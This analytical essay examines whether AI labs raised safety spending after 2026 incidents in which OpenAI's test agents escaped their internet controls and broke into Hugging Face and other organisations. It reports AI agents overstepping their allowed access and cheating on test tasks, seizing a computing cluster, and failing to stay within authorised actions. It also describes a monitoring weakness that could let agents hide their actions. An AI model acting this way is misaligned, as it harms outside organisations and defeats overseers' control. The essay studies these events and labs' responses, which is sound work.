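In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test tasks, many of which they could not solve. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. The agents also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

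Other labs disclosed similar cases. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, after a configuration error connected a test to the open internet (Exame, 2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links one outside testing firm, the Israeli start-up Irregular, to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If several labs rely on the same contractor, its mistakes can expose all of them, even those that spend heavily on their own systems.

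The Hugging Face incident also showed that OpenAI had protected its customers better than it protected outsiders. In later tests, adding the instructions and software controls that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. The company also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

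OpenAI says it used weaker safeguards in these tests to find out what the models could do. That explains why it removed restrictions from the models, but not why it left the tests unmonitored. Monitoring would have used computing power without improving anything customers buy. A shortage of money wasn't the only problem. In late May, one team had noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what it meant.

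### What did OpenAI and Anthropic do next?

| Lab and date in 2026 | Costly response | Has it ended? | Who has confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two-week pause in some training of models meant for release | Yes | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI, summer | Hold on its largest planned training run of this kind | Yes, on 28 August | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI, from August | Wider monitoring of its strongest models | No end announced | Outside reviewers found weaknesses but have not verified the repairs |
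| OpenAI, 20 September | Pause in training its most capable models | Yes, on 1 October | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI, late September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Press report |
| Anthropic, summer | Halt to outside cybersecurity tests and pause in riskier training environments | Yes, after several weeks | Anthropic only; it planned an outside review |
| Anthropic, 31 August | 150 product engineers lent to security work | No return date reported | Anthropic only |
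| Anthropic, 30 November | Next model's training put off until January, and over 100 more staff moved to safety work | No | Anthropic only |

OpenAI's summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and attributed "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new safeguards. Smaller training runs and work on customers' products continued, according to Fortune, so the pause delayed OpenAI's research without interrupting its sales.

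In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments, so it could repair the weaknesses they found. Training resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a new approach in which models train and take tests offline.

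Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems), investigated the Hugging Face incident and carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review is good evidence that OpenAI needed to do more, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI has spent or whether the repairs work.

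The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Withholding a release can directly cost a lab sales, unlike a short pause in research. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so many customers may have bought that model instead.

When Anthropic resumed cybersecurity tests on 31 August, it announced that 150 product engineers would work primarily on security. The changes protect customers as well as outsiders. For example, ITPro reports that Anthropic was reducing the number of accounts with access to customers' data or its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The engineers are on loan to another team, which suggests that they will eventually return to product work.

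Anthropic's largest delay came three months later. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was adding more than 100, including senior team leaders. Amodei said the decision was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had happened.

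Amodei also announced a trial rule for new frontier models. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, Anthropic won't use a new model for research aimed at building more powerful ones until 14 days after training it, but safety researchers can use it immediately. The rule briefly delays that research with each new model, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

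Anthropic decided on the November delay without waiting for its rivals, which is some evidence against Mowshowitz's October conclusion that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay was also significant because, by Amodei's account, the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. But it was much shorter than the kind of slowdown that might let a rival overtake Anthropic for good.

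### How large was the increase?

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This percentage is relative to the monitored work, whereas OpenAI promised its old superalignment team a share of the company's total computing power. If, for example, the monitored work used 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use another 6%. OpenAI hasn't published the share it monitors, and says the overhead varies a lot between types of work.

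Over time, monitoring could easily cost more than the pauses. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and each stopped only some of its work. Monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running the most capable models in training and tests for as long as the rule lasts, and the added cost grows as OpenAI runs those models more. The monitoring rule is therefore a better sign of lasting change than a pause that attracted more headlines.

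The staff Anthropic moved make up only about 5% of its workforce of more than 5,000, if the 150 engineers and the later 100 are different people. Assuming, for illustration, that each costs $1 million a year, the total would be $250 million, less than 0.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company may lose more from the product work these employees no longer do, especially since some of them lead technical teams.

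The delay to the next model could cost more than the staff. Anthropic's revenue was about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If a model that would have increased revenue by 5% arrives six weeks late, the company loses about $390 million in sales. It could lose much more if a rival releases a better model in those weeks, or nothing if the extra safety work prevents a later interruption.

These costs don't show what labs would have spent without the incidents. Security teams were already growing, and a lab might have planned some of the new safeguards before July. A proper comparison would need several quarters of safety spending data from before and after the incidents, which no lab has published.

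### How did customers react?

Customers were alarmed, but there is little sign that they changed what they bought. Chris Cagnazzi of the technology company Presidio called the Hugging Face break-in "extremely scary" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products, so a customer who cared only about its own service had no immediate reason to leave.

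News coverage doesn't appear to mention any customer cancelling or rewriting a contract because of the incidents. This is weak evidence that customers didn't react, because companies rarely announce such decisions, large contracts may take months to renegotiate, and customers could have asked privately for better safeguards. Their clearest public demand of Anthropic in these months was to weaken a safeguard, the rule that it would keep their data for 30 days.

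Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, much more slowly than in the second. The incidents could have contributed, since the company disclosed them early in the quarter, but Mowshowitz offered other explanations, such as the data rule and competition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. That loss came before the disclosures, so it isn't a sign of damage from them. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to an accounting change in the value of notes that investors held.

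The most direct demand for money came from Hugging Face, a victim, which asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the full records of what the agents had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Having to pay such claims would give a lab a reason to avoid harming outsiders even if its customers didn't care. There could be many claims. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times reports, though many of those cases may have done no damage.

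### How did investors react?

OpenAI does not seem to have struggled to raise money after the break-in. Its finance chief said it had ample cash from an earlier $122 billion funding round, according to Exame. By late September the company was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Sam Altman cited safety when he ruled out a stock listing in 2026, StartupCafe.ro reports, but the company had enough cash to wait.

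Anthropic's valuation also rose, from $965 billion in May to about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day on the stock exchange, according to Nolan, or less counting only the shares already issued. A 5% or 10% drop caused by the incidents would be impossible to see in these figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $65 billion by the end of July, which alone could explain a much higher valuation. Reports on the two companies' fundraising don't appear to mention any investor who required safety spending as a condition of funding.

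Anthropic's shares were up 8% at $99 on 30 November, when it announced the six-week delay to its next model, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the shares rose 64% between the low of 25 November and the close on 3 December. That averages about 10% a session over roughly five trading sessions, so 8% was unremarkable for that week. At most, the rise shows that the delay didn't cause investors to sell in large numbers.

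Fear of how investors and customers would react may still have influenced the labs. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Even if no customers left after a first accident, a company can raise its safety spending because it expects them to leave after a second, and outsiders would see the spending but not the reason for it.

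### Did the incidents create a new equilibrium?

Some people concerned with AI safety think the incidents led labs to settle at a higher level of safety spending. They argue that companies had spent too little on safety as their models became more capable, so their mistakes eventually became visible. In their view, this made the public, governments and the companies themselves take the danger more seriously, which gave companies a stronger commercial reason to invest in safety and security.

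A simple model with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose the number of serious public incidents each year is C ÷ S, where C is the models' capability and S is safety spending. Each incident per year makes labs willing to spend 10. Spending then settles where

S = 10 × C ÷ S

so S is the square root of 10C. When C is 40, labs spend 20 and have two incidents a year. If C rises to 160 but labs still spend 20, they have eight. The incidents push spending up until it reaches 40, where there are four a year. Labs end up spending twice as much and still have twice as many incidents as before, because their models are four times as capable.

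In this model, higher spending lasts only as long as its cause. If people got used to incidents, so that each one made labs willing to spend only 2.5 instead of 10, spending would fall from 40 back to 20. The investor and customer example allows hysteresis because it has two stable levels of spending, but this model has only one. Labs could be at a higher equilibrium now and still cut spending once the public lost interest.

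The argument also implies that donations can partly displace labs' own safety spending. Suppose a charity pays for 18 units of safety work that labs would otherwise do themselves. Incidents become rarer, so labs face less pressure and cut their own spending from 40 units to 32. Total spending rises by only 10 units, to 50. A charity might achieve more by funding research that companies have no commercial reason to do, or by persuading governments to act.

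Some supporters of the argument go further and think that preventing small, visible incidents can do harm by making governments less likely to act before a bigger one. This reasoning is risky because small incidents hurt people, and nobody can be sure that useful warnings will come before a disaster. Labs might also respond to an incident by making problems harder to see, which would lower the pressure on them without making anyone safer.

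Little of the evidence from customers and investors supports the claim that commercial incentives rose. The labs' behaviour did visibly change, but at least three other causes could explain that.

### A passing response to attention

Labs might have acted because journalists and politicians were watching. The short pauses fit this explanation. OpenAI resumed training within weeks, and Anthropic resumed its tests before an outside review of its incidents had finished. But both labs kept making changes well after July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still lists isolated test environments and close monitoring among the company's safeguards.

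Public attention hadn't faded by then, so the continued spending doesn't rule out this explanation. Nolan reports that on the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. Amodei announced his company's delay 11 days later. He had good reason to show a worried public that Anthropic was careful, even if he also believed the delay was necessary.

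### Fear of regulation

Officials were pressuring labs at the same time. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed in September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were deciding how to respond to their incidents.

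In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies promised to have an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. President Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI. The accord came too late to explain the summer's pauses and staff moves, but it could explain spending from October onwards, because the companies then had a reason to prepare for the audits they had promised.

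Labs may also have spent money on safety to try to avoid stricter laws. Exame reports that OpenAI argued in September for international safety standards that would not work as licences or require approval before a release. Anthropic, by contrast, has asked for regulators to have much stronger powers over itself and its rivals. Mathur reports that Amodei's November proposals would let regulators block the training or internal use of a dangerous model. These requests make it less likely that Anthropic's extra spending was mainly meant to avoid regulation.

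### A technical need to contain stronger models

Labs may have spent more simply because stronger models are harder to control. OpenAI attributed its August measures to both the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. It would probably have needed tighter security for Astra even without the break-in. OpenAI's rules also depend on capability. It monitors all tool use during training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and applies further requirements to Astra.

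Poor containment hurt OpenAI too. Its agents caused an outage in its own research systems and gained full control of one of its computing clusters. Many agents also kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had found the answer they needed, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test. Safeguards that stop this kind of behaviour save a lab time and computing power, so it would have reason to pay for them even if no customer or investor asked.

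This explanation best fits the pattern of spending, but the incidents still mattered. OpenAI already had monitoring software that could have caught the agents, but began using it much more widely only after the break-in, so the incident seems to have changed how much OpenAI valued the software. Similarly, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models, while saying that its own arguments would probably still support the old rating of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The incidents had made Anthropic less certain, although it had no new evidence that the danger was greater.

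### What would a lasting change look like?

A year without a serious public incident would help to separate the explanations, because each makes a different prediction about it.

| Main cause of the higher spending | What would happen in a quiet year |
|---|---|
| Public attention | Spending falls as attention fades |
| Fear of regulation | Spending holds up while investigations and new laws remain likely |
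| Stronger models | Spending rises with each more capable model, but can fall for older ones |
| Investors and customers who now expect safety | Spending stays up even for models no more capable than today's |

The first useful evidence should come in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start training its next model. HuffPost Greece reports that the company may delay training further if it isn't satisfied with its progress. A further delay would be strong evidence that its safety standards affect its decisions, especially if a rival had released a better model in the meantime. Starting on time would be weaker evidence, since Anthropic could have either met its standards or lowered them. If Anthropic published those standards before January, outsiders could tell which had happened.

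Labs could easily report staff numbers. If Anthropic's 150 engineers return to product work and nobody replaces them, that part of the increase was temporary. If the company hires permanent security staff to replace them, the total could stay the same.

OpenAI could also update its 20% estimate for each new model. A lower figure might reflect less thorough monitoring, or better software that catches the same misconduct with less computing power. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much of the company's work it monitored and how many planted examples of misconduct the monitors caught. METR and Redwood could check both, and also check whether the weaknesses they found in October are gone.

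Customers' contracts would be the best evidence that expectations have changed. Before July, a business had little reason to ask how a lab contained the models it was still testing. If large customers start to require proof of containment when they renew in 2027, and labs that can't provide it lose sales, investors will have a commercial reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people. The evidence would be even stronger if labs that have had no public incident started to offer the same proof.
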